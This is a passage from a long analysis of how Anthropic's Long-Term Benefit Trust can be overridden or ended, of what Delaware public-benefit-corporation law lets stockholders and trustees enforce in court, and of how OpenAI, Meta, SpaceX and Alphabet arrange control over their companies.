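This board vote makes the charter rule an odd failsafe, because stockholders would most want an override when the trustees had filled the board with loyal directors, and two of those directors could have blocked it. Delaware law creates the same problem even without a special threshold, because a board must propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's description of the override would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter rule, and suggested it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

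### Who could have blocked the vote?

According to Financial Express's report on the revised prospectus of November 2026, each of the seven founders held 3.6% to 3.7% of the Class A stock just before the offering, or about a quarter in total. Most of the voting stock under the old charter presumably became Class A, so the founders probably held close to a quarter of the votes in the last months before the listing.

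In a single vote with an 85% threshold, all the other stockholders together would have had about 74.5%, so they would have needed at least three founders to vote with them. Five founders acting together could have blocked the vote. Four would have had about 14.6%, just short of what they needed to block it, but could have done so with the support of a holder with another half a per cent.

Separate votes gave the founders a stronger position. The seven founders have nearly equal holdings, so five of them hold about 71% of the founders' stock, short of the 75% threshold. Any two founders could therefore have blocked this route. These numbers would change if the definition of "Founders", which the charter took from a separate voting agreement, included anyone else.

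The Series A investors also had a separate vote. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has funded a lot of AI safety work, led that round in 2021, and the funding documents already described the committee that became the trust. These investors knew about the plan from the beginning and some supported its purpose, so they would probably have been reluctant to abolish it. Employees had no separate vote, although their voting shares counted in the single vote.

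In May 2024, Stein-Perlman worried that Amazon and Google might together control enough stock to overrule the trust. This worry was largely mistaken, since it later became public that neither company held voting shares. In the last year before the listing, reaching either threshold would have required both outside investors and several founders.

### A charter with no override?

Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026. The pseudonymous blogger loops read that version and found no provision letting other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed the Class T stock to convert into ordinary common stock, but only if the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shares consented. The blogger concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust's own documents.

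The two readers may have interpreted similar rules differently. This seems more likely than Anthropic having removed the override from the charter between the two readings. The 2024 charter defined the Transfer Approval Threshold in the section on converting the Class T stock. Stein-Perlman noted in a footnote that this stock would exist until the trust chose to convert it, and that the company apparently could not disempower the trust while the stock existed. He wrote that this reading "seems crazy" and suspected he had misunderstood something.

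Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights, and the trust is the only holder of Class T stock. The trust could therefore normally veto such an amendment, whatever the other stockholders decided. The 75% and 85% thresholds may have been an extra condition that stopped the stockholders from taking the trustees' power and also stopped the trustees from giving it up too easily or passing it to someone else.

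A merger might get around this protection. Delaware courts have generally held that the special class vote does not apply when a merger, rather than an amendment, removes a class's rights. Lawyers usually address this by making the charter's protective clauses cover mergers. Stein-Perlman found several such protections for the trust and thought they were consistent with an attempt to make it independent, though he said he lacked the background to judge whether they were complete. The board would also have to approve a merger, which gives the trust's directors a chance to stop it.

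### The rule since the listing

Anthropic describes the Class T share's powers on the cover of its prospectus but does not explain there how anyone could end them. Libnanews, which worked from the final prospectus, reported that the share has its own amendment conditions, separate from those for the founders' Class F share, but did not say what they are.

Mowshowitz gives the clearest account. After reading the October filing closely, he concluded that the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E stock carries votes on a few limited matters, which fits this reading well. So does the founders' special rule for ending the trust, which would be pointless if their share had no vote on the question.

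If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic must have changed the old rule, which required 85% in a single vote, because founders and employees could not reach that alone. The founders have about 61% of the general vote since the listing, counting the Class F share and their own stock. NPR put employees' holdings at $232 billion, which would be about 2.8 billion shares at the offering price. Even if all of these were Class A shares with a vote, they would add only about 19%, bringing the total to about 80%. Anthropic has therefore either lowered the threshold or, more probably, given each group its own vote.

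Ending the trust requires all seven founders to agree, so any one of them can block it. The trust is harder to end than it was before the listing, when it took two founders to block the separate votes and five to block the single vote. It may become easier to end as founders leave. If the rule counts only current members, three people could cast the founders' vote once four had left.

Several important details are still unclear:

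- whether employees vote per person or according to how much they own;
- what majority of them must agree;
- whether Class A holders or the board must also approve;
- whether former employees keep a vote.

Employees are in some ways a good choice to vote on changes to the trust. They see how the company treats safety, and many of them joined because of its mission. Several thousand people are also harder to pressure than a few directors. But Anthropic's management can influence who votes through hiring and firing, and the average employee may own tens of millions of dollars of stock. If the trustees were delaying a very profitable model, employees would have a financial reason to vote to weaken or abolish the trust.

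The founders have an even more direct interest in abolishing the trust. If it ended and its four seats became ordinary ones, they could presumably use their majority of the general vote to elect the whole board. The trust can't be abolished unless the founders agree unanimously, but they would gain the most from abolishing it, and they are also the company leaders it exists to check.

Public investors, on the other hand, have lost influence over the trust. Gioino (2026) wrote that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, published the day Anthropic announced its confidential filing to go public. The title described the old rule fairly, though even then investors needed the support of some founders. It does not fit the listed company, because no outside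 coalition can reach a majority of the general vote, let alone a supermajority, while the founders' share exists.

### The unpublished agreements

The trust agreement would easily settle much of this, but it was not public on 7 October 2026, when loops noted that the trust does not have to make any public filings of its own. The voting agreement, to which the trust was apparently a party, was not public either.

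Anthropic's listing should have made more of the terms public, since US securities rules require a company going public to file its charter and material contracts with its prospectus. The company may leave out some confidential details, but anyone can read the new charter. It is less certain that Anthropic also filed the trust agreement, because the trust is a separate body and the company's lawyers would have had to decide that the rule covers the agreement. No press account of the filing seems to quote it. The old voting agreement may no longer matter much, because such agreements among a private company's investors usually end when the company goes public.

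The 2024 charter set a threshold for the founders' votes but left the definition of a founder to the unpublished voting agreement. If the parties to that agreement could amend it, they might have been able to change who counted towards the threshold while leaving the charter as it was. Also, if the trust agreement sets how many trustees must consent to a change, a reader of the charter cannot tell whether the trust's consent requires five trustees or two.

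Anthropic is asking the public, as well as its investors, to rely on the trust, and the public cannot judge how durable it is without knowing the rules for ending it. There are some reasons to keep trust agreements private. A hostile bidder who knew every threshold would know which holders to approach, and the agreement may contain personal details about the trustees' pay. Neither reason justifies hiding the rules for ending the trust. Stein-Perlman suggested in 2024 that an auditor could read the agreement and publish an impression of it, which would still be useful if the company does not want to publish the whole text.

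### If the Class T share ends or changes hands

Anthropic has provisions for the possibility that the Class T stock will disappear. According to the Reuters report in The Standard, the October 2026 prospectus says these provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It also says that if someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission obtained the stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

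This is a fairly weak protection. A new holder could choose most of the board, subject to the nominating committee's say over the seventh director. Those directors would have to balance profit against the public benefit, but the legal test is lenient. A holder who wanted to cut safety testing would have to find directors who sincerely thought less testing was a better balance, which might not be difficult. Under Delaware's default rules, a company can also change its stated benefit or give up public benefit status by an ordinary charter amendment, though Anthropic's charter may have stricter requirements.

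Since the trustees cannot sell the share, any transfer would probably result from the trust ending or moving to a new legal form. The trust agreement may name who receives the trust's property when it ends. If the share went back to Anthropic, the company could cancel it, and the trust's board seats would become ordinary ones. If it went to another independent body, such as a university or a new trust, the arrangement could continue with different people.

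If the trust ended while the founders' share still existed, the founders would elect most or all of the board. If the founders' share had already lapsed, the Class A holders would elect every director. The main obstacle to a hostile buyer would then be the staggered terms, because the buyer would need two annual meetings to win four of the seven seats.

### Is the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman first argued against the trust on AI Lab Watch in May 2024, before he had read the charter. He noted that stockholders could change the trust without its consent, that Anthropic had not published the size of the majority they needed, and that a few large investors might be able to reach it. Even if stockholders never used this power, he argued, trustees who expected to be overruled might avoid annoying them. He could hardly imagine why Anthropic would withhold the thresholds unless they would make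 the company look bad.

He objected to the secrecy, and did not claim that the trust should have as much power as possible. He accepted that others might need power over it, for example if it collapsed or did something illegitimate, or just to satisfy investors.

He obtained the charter a few weeks later and called its absence of bad terms "a small positive update", but he still thought the early thresholds were pretty low. He expected most of the stockholders' real power over the trust to come from the trust agreement, which he could not see. One of his worries was that the company and some stockholders had the right to enforce that agreement in court. He later relayed an outsider's view, which he had not verified, that this right was a normal feature of Delaware law and would matter only if the trustees broke the rules.

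His argument from secrecy looks weaker in hindsight. Anthropic had not published the charter's thresholds either, and they turned out to be quite demanding, so the company evidently kept some terms private that would have helped its case. The argument about the threat of an override is stronger. It does not depend on anyone ever using the power, and it fits the fact that, as far as outsiders can see, the trust has never removed a director or publicly disagreed with management. But the trust may also have had no serious reason to do either.

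Readers of his post disagreed about what to conclude from so little evidence. One replied that boards and similar bodies are seldom very effective, especially in extreme cases, so people should expect little of the trust until they see substantial evidence that it works. Another asked whether such bodies fail because of their design or because of how people run them. Here, the override is a design problem that better rules could fix. The trust's long vacancies and lack of a safety specialist come from how it is run, and the trustees could fix them without changing any documents.

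In a 2025 online discussion, a defender of the trust stressed that its right to appoint a majority of directors could not be changed without its approval, except through "some extremely difficult amendments". That was roughly correct for the 85% rule then about to apply. A critic in the same discussion largely accepted that the trust had strong legal powers, but doubted that it had much influence in practice. The critic thought that Anthropic had played down the trust's influence to reassure investors after the OpenAI crisis, and that this had weakened the trust, because an institution's power depends partly on what people believe about it.

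The critic's argument implies that if directors and employees believe the trustees would really replace people, they will take the trustees' advice seriously, and the trustees may never have to act. If everyone expects the founders to end the trust as soon as it becomes inconvenient, its legal majority on the board will give it little real power. The critic suggested that Dario Amodei tell his staff clearly that he would not manoeuvre against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees should not do so either. Now that the company is listed, he could also promise not to vote to end the trust during such a dispute. One founder's refusal is enough to block that vote, so the promise would protect the trust as long as he kept it and stayed in Founder LLC.

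### What an override protects and endangers

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, whose work with Idan Reiter treats the guardians of a company's mission as a danger to that mission, thinks the override is what makes Anthropic's arrangement workable. He told Gioino that it constrains trustees, who "don't want to be thrown out". He expected the trustees to back off if investors strongly opposed their plans, so they could push the company in a certain direction but not go too far.

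Fried and Stein-Perlman describe almost the same mechanism but disagree about whether it is good. Much of the disagreement is about which mistake is more likely and which would do more harm. Fried worries that trustees will overreach, perhaps decades from now, when people with very different views may hold the seats. Stein-Perlman worries that trustees will give way to stockholders. The trust's designers expected conflict mainly in rare, extreme cases, when stockholders would probably object most strongly to what the trustees wanted to do. An override that makes the trustees back off whenever stockholders object strongly would therefore fail in the cases that matter most.

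The override also protects against problems unrelated to profit. Trustees could become too close to a government, or keep choosing friends as successors until no trustee held a different view. The trust could also run out of members. It fell to three in 2026, and if the last trustee died or resigned before electing anyone else, someone would need the authority to appoint new trustees, unless the trust agreement already provides for this. Because the company calls its arrangement an experiment, it would be strange to make the trust permanent and leave nobody able to correct it.

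A good override would let stockholders deal with these problems without letting them win ordinary arguments over particular decisions. The old rule partly achieved this by requiring a very broad coalition, since founders, early investors and later investors would seldom all want the same thing. The rule since the listing, if Mowshowitz reads it correctly, relies on a narrower group. Founders and employees work for the same company and own the same stock, and many of them would probably take the same side in a dispute between the trustees and management. The requirement that all seven founders agree is a serious obstacle, but it depends on at least one of them being willing to hold out against the others.

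If a vote to end the trust took effect only after a year, and the trustees kept all their powers in the meantime, the founders could still remove a trust that had gone badly wrong, but not in time to rescue a particular product launch. A year would be too long if the trustees were doing serious damage, so a court might need the power to suspend them sooner. Anthropic's trust agreement may already include some kind of waiting period.

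The rule will matter more once the founders' share has lapsed, because the founders would no longer hold a majority of the general vote. If ending the trust still required their consent, the trust might become impossible to end, and the trustees would be answerable mainly to one another and the courts. If the founders' part in the decision passed to the Class A holders instead, public investors would gain a say that they do not have now.

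## Who can go to court if directors or trustees neglect the mission?

Courts can deal with neglect that no vote has corrected, but only if somebody has the right to sue. Stockholders can sue directors who ignore Anthropic's public benefit, and the company can sue trustees who break the trust agreement. Humanity, the mission's stated beneficiary, has no right to bring either suit.

### What a Class T director owes the trust

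Delaware directors owe their duties to the corporation and all its stockholders, regardless of who elected them, so a director elected by the trust owes it no special loyalty. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also balance the interests listed in the statute. These duties cover the trust only as a stockholder with one share out of about 13 billion.

Delaware courts presume that directors exercise independent judgment, whoever chose them. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), a case about MPower's rescue financing, one of the two lenders had two designees on the company's board, and the plaintiffs called one of them conflicted for that reason alone. The judge wrote in a footnote that designation by a party to a deal does not by itself create a conflict. The same presumption should cover the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects.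 It would be weaker for someone who was both a trustee and a director, because that person would owe duties to both the trust and the company, but nobody at Anthropic seems to hold both posts.

Suppose the trustees ask a Class T director to vote to delay a new model by six months. The director studies the test results and concludes that the model is safe enough and that the delay would mostly help a less careful competitor. The director should then vote against the delay. The trustees can respond by removing the director without proving misconduct, at least if the director holds one of the three seats they control outright. The director should not vote for the delay simply because the trustees asked, since a vote cast without studying the question would be uninformed and lose the statute's protection.

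In 2023, TheWrap expected some tension because the directors would have responsibilities to shareholders but would not easily forget who nominated them and why. This tension may not arise often, because the trustees can choose directors who share their concerns, and on most hard questions the balance directors must strike is loose enough that they can lawfully vote either way.

### How the statute protects directors

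A director of a public benefit corporation satisfies the balancing duty with a decision that is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. Dario Amodei, whose fortune is about $20 billion, could therefore vote for releasing a model early, raising the value of his shares, and still count as disinterested. Companies routinely pay directors in stock, so a stricter rule might disqualify most boards. But under the current rule, a court will mostly disregard the financial interest that led Anthropic to create the trust.

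Directors also face little financial risk. A Delaware company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), if a director has no conflict of interest, failing to meet the balancing requirement doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of such a clause, unless the charter says otherwise. Anthropic could use its charter to make directors personally liable for ignoring the public benefit, but this might make good directors harder to recruit.

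CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that, before the listing, Anthropic told investors in its filings that the board is protected from liability when it makes informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests, and warned them that the board might not resolve conflicts in favour of shareholders. The protection also applies when such a decision goes against the public.

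### The price of a lawsuit

Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares between them or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the listing price of $83, the minimum works out as follows:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, so 24,097 shares.

Since the listing, plaintiffs can qualify to sue with $2 million of Anthropic's stock, which was about 0.0002% of the total at the offering price. Before the listing they needed 2%, or about 260 million shares, which would cost roughly $21.6 billion at that price. The stock is valued on the day the plaintiffs file, so after the first day's rise of 38% they needed only about 17,500 shares. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings, so a hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could qualify together.

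The test is based on share ownership, so Amazon and Google could sue even though they have no general vote. Many employees could qualify on their own, since their average holding is worth about $44 million. The trust does not qualify, because it owns only one share, which has no market price, and its trustees hold no equity. Although Anthropic created the trust to protect the balance, the trust could enforce it in court only if ordinary stockholders joined as plaintiffs.

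The trust can still sue over its own rights. If Anthropic refused to recognise a director whom the trustees had elected, or withheld information it had promised them by contract, the trust could sue as a stockholder or as a party to the contract, because neither claim concerns how directors balance competing interests. Delaware has a fast procedure for disputes over whether someone is a valid director. The trust's legal position is therefore stronger when it defends its power to appoint directors than when it objects to their decisions.

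Plaintiffs must also meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf. They generally must have owned stock when the board made the decision, so a campaign group could not buy shares after a reckless release and then sue over it. They must also usually ask the board to bring the claim first, or show that asking would be pointless because too many directors have conflicts of interest.

Members of the public cannot sue directors for neglecting the mission, because under section 365(b) directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Allowing such suits would be impractical. Anthropic's stated benefit is the long-term good of humanity, so if everyone with an interest in it could sue, about eight billion people would have that right. Many of them disagree about what the company should do, including whether to stop a model or speed it up. People whom a model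 injures can still sue under ordinary law, and governments can enforce their own rules, but neither kind of action addresses whether the board balanced its duties properly.

Only stockholders can sue over the mission, and one whose lawsuit forced Anthropic to delay a profitable model would probably lose money. A rich person or charity that cared about safety could spend $2 million on the shares needed to sue and treat any loss as a donation. This was hardly possible before the listing, and it may be the main way the listing helps enforce the mission.

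### What the courts have decided

Courts have decided very few cases on public benefit corporations, and no Delaware court seems to have found that a board broke the balancing duty. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) describes *Drakes Landing* as the first substantial guidance on what a plaintiff must plead to overcome section 365(b). CNA notes that the online marketplace Etsy cited legal uncertainty in 2017 as one reason for not becoming a public benefit corporation.

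MPower's stockholders had complaints that would seem serious in an ordinary company. The deal let lenders convert their debt into stock at $2.25 a share, though investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. Holders of more than half the stock objected in writing and asked for a vote. The chief executive and a lawyer for the company had also recommended a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one.

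The stockholders still lost before any trial. They conceded that the committee members were disinterested and that the evidence could not show gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. They alleged only that the committee should have looked harder for a better price. Cook held that plaintiffs must show the directors failed to inform themselves about the three interests they have to balance, and price concerns only one of them. The stockholders also could not show that no sensible person would have approved the committee's decision, because that test requires the company to have received practically nothing, and MPower had received cash it urgently needed.

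The rule about the three interests could make a lawsuit over safety harder to win. Gibson Dunn and Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) both read it as requiring a failure on all three. Read literally, it would protect a board that studied revenue for months and never asked about danger, because that board was well informed about one interest. A later court would probably avoid this result, because directors cannot balance an interest they ignore. But a plaintiff suing over safety would have to win that argument first.

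Such a plaintiff should also ask for board papers before suing. Cook criticised the stockholders for relying on the absence of any record of balancing when they had not used their right to inspect company records. At Anthropic, minutes showing that directors approved a release without seeing the safety report would be good evidence, but the claim would probably fail if the minutes showed that they read it and went ahead anyway.

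Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the ruling, which depended heavily on the plaintiffs' concessions and which a higher court may review. Cook also left open whether judges should review a public benefit corporation's sale of control more closely, by asking whether the directors struck a balance within a reasonable range. Even if they should, that closer review would apply to sales of control, and a decision to release a model would ordinarily get the more lenient treatment.

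### A very high bid

The ruling matters most when somebody offers a lot of money for the company. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 for about $44 billion. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk "the wrong guy to police the public square", he said, refusing the offer would have broken their duties to stockholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

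This slightly overstates the law. An ordinary Delaware board that has not put the company up for sale can often refuse a high bid if it honestly believes the company will be worth more on its own. Twitter's directors would have struggled to make that case because their own advisers valued the company at much less than the bid. Once a board decides to sell control for cash, it must look for the best price. Cook quoted Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who wrote that such a board cannot consider which bidder would be the most responsible steward.

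If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have weighed the effect of a sale on users and public debate, and could have refused Musk or sold to a lower bidder whom they trusted more. But nothing would have forced them to do so, and the law would equally have protected an informed decision to accept his offer.

Since Anthropic's listing, the founders could use their majority of the general vote to reject any merger, so the directors' freedom matters most when the founders want to sell. For example, a company with a poor safety record might offer twice the market price, with all seven founders in favour. The merger would still need the board's approval, and the trust's directors could vote against it after studying all three interests. Stockholders who lost the premium would have little chance of winning damages from them. Directors of an ordinary company who turned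 down so much money on safety grounds would face a much greater risk of liability.

### Who can enforce the trust agreement?

The trustees also have legal duties under the trust agreement. In the 2023 design, the company and long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce the agreement, but Morley and colleagues did not say how much of the equity a group needed or how long it had to hold it. It is unclear whether the listing changed either requirement, or whether public investors could now form such a group.

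The company's right to take the trust to court was one of Zach Stein-Perlman's worries on AI Lab Watch. The worry is understandable, because the trust is supposed to check the company on the public's behalf.

Someone must be able to take the trustees to court, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue. Without a named enforcer, a trustee who sold a vote to a bidder might face no legal challenge except from the other trustees. An enforcer's power is much narrower than the stockholder override, which Fried (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, calls a "kill switch". Stockholders can use the override to rewrite the trustees' instructions, whereas an enforcer can only ask a court to hold the trustees to the existing ones.

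The reply explains why the agreement names an enforcer, but not why it chooses the company and its stockholders. They have a reason to sue trustees who are too demanding, but hardly any reason to sue trustees who are too passive. The trust's purpose includes the company's pursuit of profit as well as its mission, so stockholders could argue that trustees who delayed a valuable model had neglected half of their task. If the trustees instead let management do as it liked for ten years, the company and its stockholders would probably be content.

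The company's own right to sue the trustees also creates conflicts of interest. If the board decides whether to sue, directors whom the trustees can remove would help make that decision. If management can decide alone, executives could sue the body that is meant to oversee them. Anthropic could fix most of these problems by naming one more enforcer with no stake in the company, such as a university or a retired judge, who could act if the trustees stopped doing their job.

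### Could stockholders sue the trust?

In Delaware, a controlling stockholder owes its own duties to the company and the other stockholders. Nasdaq already treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust, but Delaware has its own definition of a controlling stockholder, which it added to section 144 of its corporation law in March 2025. A holder qualifies if it has most of the votes for directors who make up a majority of the board, or the right to fill a majority of seats with people it chooses. A holder with at least a third of the general vote can also qualify if it has enough power over management.

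The trust has all the votes for the four Class T directors, so it seems to meet the first test for a controlling stockholder. It could argue that it controls only three seats, because a committee must consent to the seventh director. The consent rule weakens the trust on the board but might therefore help it in court. Founder LLC could also qualify through its 50.1% of the general vote, although that vote elects only three directors. Anthropic might then have two controlling stockholders.

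Most claims against controlling stockholders concern deals in which the controller gains something that other stockholders do not. Under the amended section 144, a controller can usually protect such a deal by getting approval from either a committee of disinterested directors or a vote of disinterested stockholders. According to Greco and Guarnera, a deal that takes the company private needs both. The trust has no money in Anthropic and little reason to make deals with it, so these rules should seldom affect it.

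A claim over how the trust uses its votes is more plausible. In a 2024 case, the controlling stockholder of the retailer Sears Hometown had removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop the board from liquidating the company. The Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses its votes in this way must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. It accepted that the stockholder had acted in good faith to prevent what he saw as a mistake. Trustees who replaced three directors to stop a release would be doing something similar.

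The 2025 amendments reduced the danger for trustees, because a controlling stockholder now owes damages only for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit, and no longer for carelessness. Trustees who made an honest mistake should therefore be safe from damages on this claim, though a court could perhaps still block what they had done. They could not rely on section 365(b), which protects directors. Gibson Dunn notes that the section's text does not resolve claims about a controller's own duties, and that the court in *Drakes Landing* did not decide the question.

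The founders are more likely to face a claim of this kind. Legal 500's columnist, a deal lawyer, wrote in November 2026 that any step affecting a founder's control now attracts a lawsuit in Delaware, citing the cases against Cloudflare and Meta. If Anthropic's founders voted to end the trust and then filled its board seats themselves, other stockholders could argue that the founders had gained a benefit that nobody else shared. The founders' safest defense would be prior approval from a committee of disinterested directors, whose obvious members would be the directors the trust chose.

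## How do other AI developers arrange control?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the closest equivalent to Anthropic's trust. The attorneys general (chief legal officers) of two states supervise it, whereas no public official seems to have the specific job of suing Anthropic's trustees if they neglect their duties. At Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which also develop advanced models, the founders hold most of the votes and no separate body is responsible for protecting a mission.

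The table compares the five companies. The Anthropic column describes the rules since the listing, except where it says otherwise.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | SpaceX, owner of xAI | Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects directors? | The trust elects three and nominates a fourth, who needs a committee's consent; the founders' votes decide three | The OpenAI Foundation elects all of them | Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide | Elon Musk's votes decide | Larry Page's and Sergey Brin's votes decide if they agree |
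| Who removes them? | The trust and the founders, each for their own seats | The Foundation; other stockholders can remove up to a third in a year | Zuckerberg | Musk | Page and Brin |
| Does the controller have money at stake? | The trust has none; the founders own about 13% | About 26% of the company in October 2025 | About 13% | A large minority stake | A minority stake |
| Who can take control away? | From the trust, apparently the founders with the employees | Only the Foundation itself | Nobody without his consent | Nobody without his consent | Nobody without their consent |
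| What must the controller be told? | Before the listing, the trust got notice of some actions; the rule since then is unclear | The head of its safety committee gets whatever the company's directors get | He runs the company | He runs the company | Both sit on the board |
| Which public authority watches the controller? | None in particular | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | None in particular | None in particular | None in particular |
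| What can outsiders read? | The charter, but apparently not the trust agreement | The charter and the agreement with California, but not the safety committee's contract | The charter and stock market filings | The charter and stock market filings | The charter and stock market filings |
| Who can stop a release that the chief executive wants? | A majority of the board | The Foundation's safety committee | The board, which he can replace | The board, which he can replace | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |

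### OpenAI's special shares

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the two, leaving the nonprofit with charitable projects and no control of the business. It dropped that plan under pressure from the attorneys general, and on 28 October 2025 it completed the restructuring, which OpenAI's *Our structure* describes. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation with the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity.

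The OpenAI Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and to replace any of them at any time. Anthropic's Class T share serves the same purpose but doesn't cover the whole board. OpenAI's Class N shares are unrelated to the non-voting Class N shares that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic.

OpenAI's Class N shares also carry vetoes, which Anthropic's trust seems to lack. The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that lists them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

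- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its stated mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other stock that votes on the election of directors, with an exception for some shares used in acquisitions;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

The last veto also covers changes made through a merger, which Delaware's ordinary class vote generally does not cover. So someone who bought every other share in OpenAI still could not elect a director, sell the company or change the Foundation's rights.

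Such a buyer could still remove a few directors. Stockholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original plan. Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board this way in any twelve months.

That vote would be hard to win. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the stock, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If every share counted equally, the other stockholders would have needed about nine-tenths of the stock that the Foundation did not own, and could not have won without Microsoft. Later share sales have presumably diluted the Foundation a little. Even if investors removed directors, the Foundation would choose the replacements. The coalition still worries that investors would try to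 remove the directors who care most about the mission.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a great deal of money at stake. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. It also holds a warrant, which gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. By December 2026 the Foundation had assets of $167 billion and was the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times.

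If nearly all of that is OpenAI stock, a safety delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost the Foundation about $8 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. A sincere director might see that as a reason to release the model, and Not For Private Gain says the warrant in particular could make the Foundation favour speed. The stake does help with enforcement, because it is easily large enough for the Foundation to sue the company's directors over how they balance their duties, which Anthropic's trust cannot do.

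The Foundation can lose its Class N shares only if its own board decides to give them up, and the memorandum has no equivalent of the stockholder override in Anthropic's trust. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who favours an override, told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", when the board dismissed Sam Altman. He doubts that the present directors will do anything drastic, but worries about their successors. OpenAI's design therefore gives more protection against investors than Anthropic's does, but less against mistakes by the people who control the special shares.

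### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's power over the company would be more convincing if different people ran the two. Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. The other two, Paul Christiano and safety committee chair Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

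OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success moving together. The overlap also solves a problem that Anthropic's trustees have, because directors who sit on both boards see the company's papers and do not depend on management to brief them. However, the Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, and nine of the Foundation's own directors would be judging themselves when they used it. If the company's board unanimously approved a reckless product, the Foundation could not reverse the decision unless at least four of those nine changed their minds and joined Kolter and Christiano.

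Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she thinks that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The attorneys general tried to address this by requiring annual training on the duties directors owe to each board, which seems a weak remedy for such a large conflict.

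Several directors have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are important OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI promised that most of the company's directors would be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

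OpenAI also made it harder to dismiss its chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) describes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissal requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit's board as before.

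The company's board now appears to have nine members, and Altman is the only employee among them. Removing him would take six votes from the other eight, so any three could block it. The Foundation could get around this rule by replacing directors. If only four of the eight voted to remove him, the motion would fail. But if Kolter and Christiano agreed with those four, the six would be a majority of the Foundation's eleven directors. Assuming the Foundation decides by simple majority, they could replace two of Altman's defenders on the company's board and win a second vote by six to two.

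That would be easier than at Anthropic, where the trust controls only three of the four votes it needs. But at least four of the six would have to be willing to remove colleagues they sit with on two boards.

### The safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model, which Anthropic's trustees apparently cannot do. Under the memorandum, the committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the model passes the company's own safety tests. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

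Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had formally requested a release delay twice. He said its requests for more data had also delayed releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence of oversight in practice than anything public about Anthropic's trust, whose best-known contribution is encouraging a limited release of Claude Mythos. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, or for how long, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever blocked something that Altman badly wanted.

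Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group assesses a model's risks, and then the chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether it is safe enough to release. An approved release therefore goes ahead unless the committee notices a problem and steps in.

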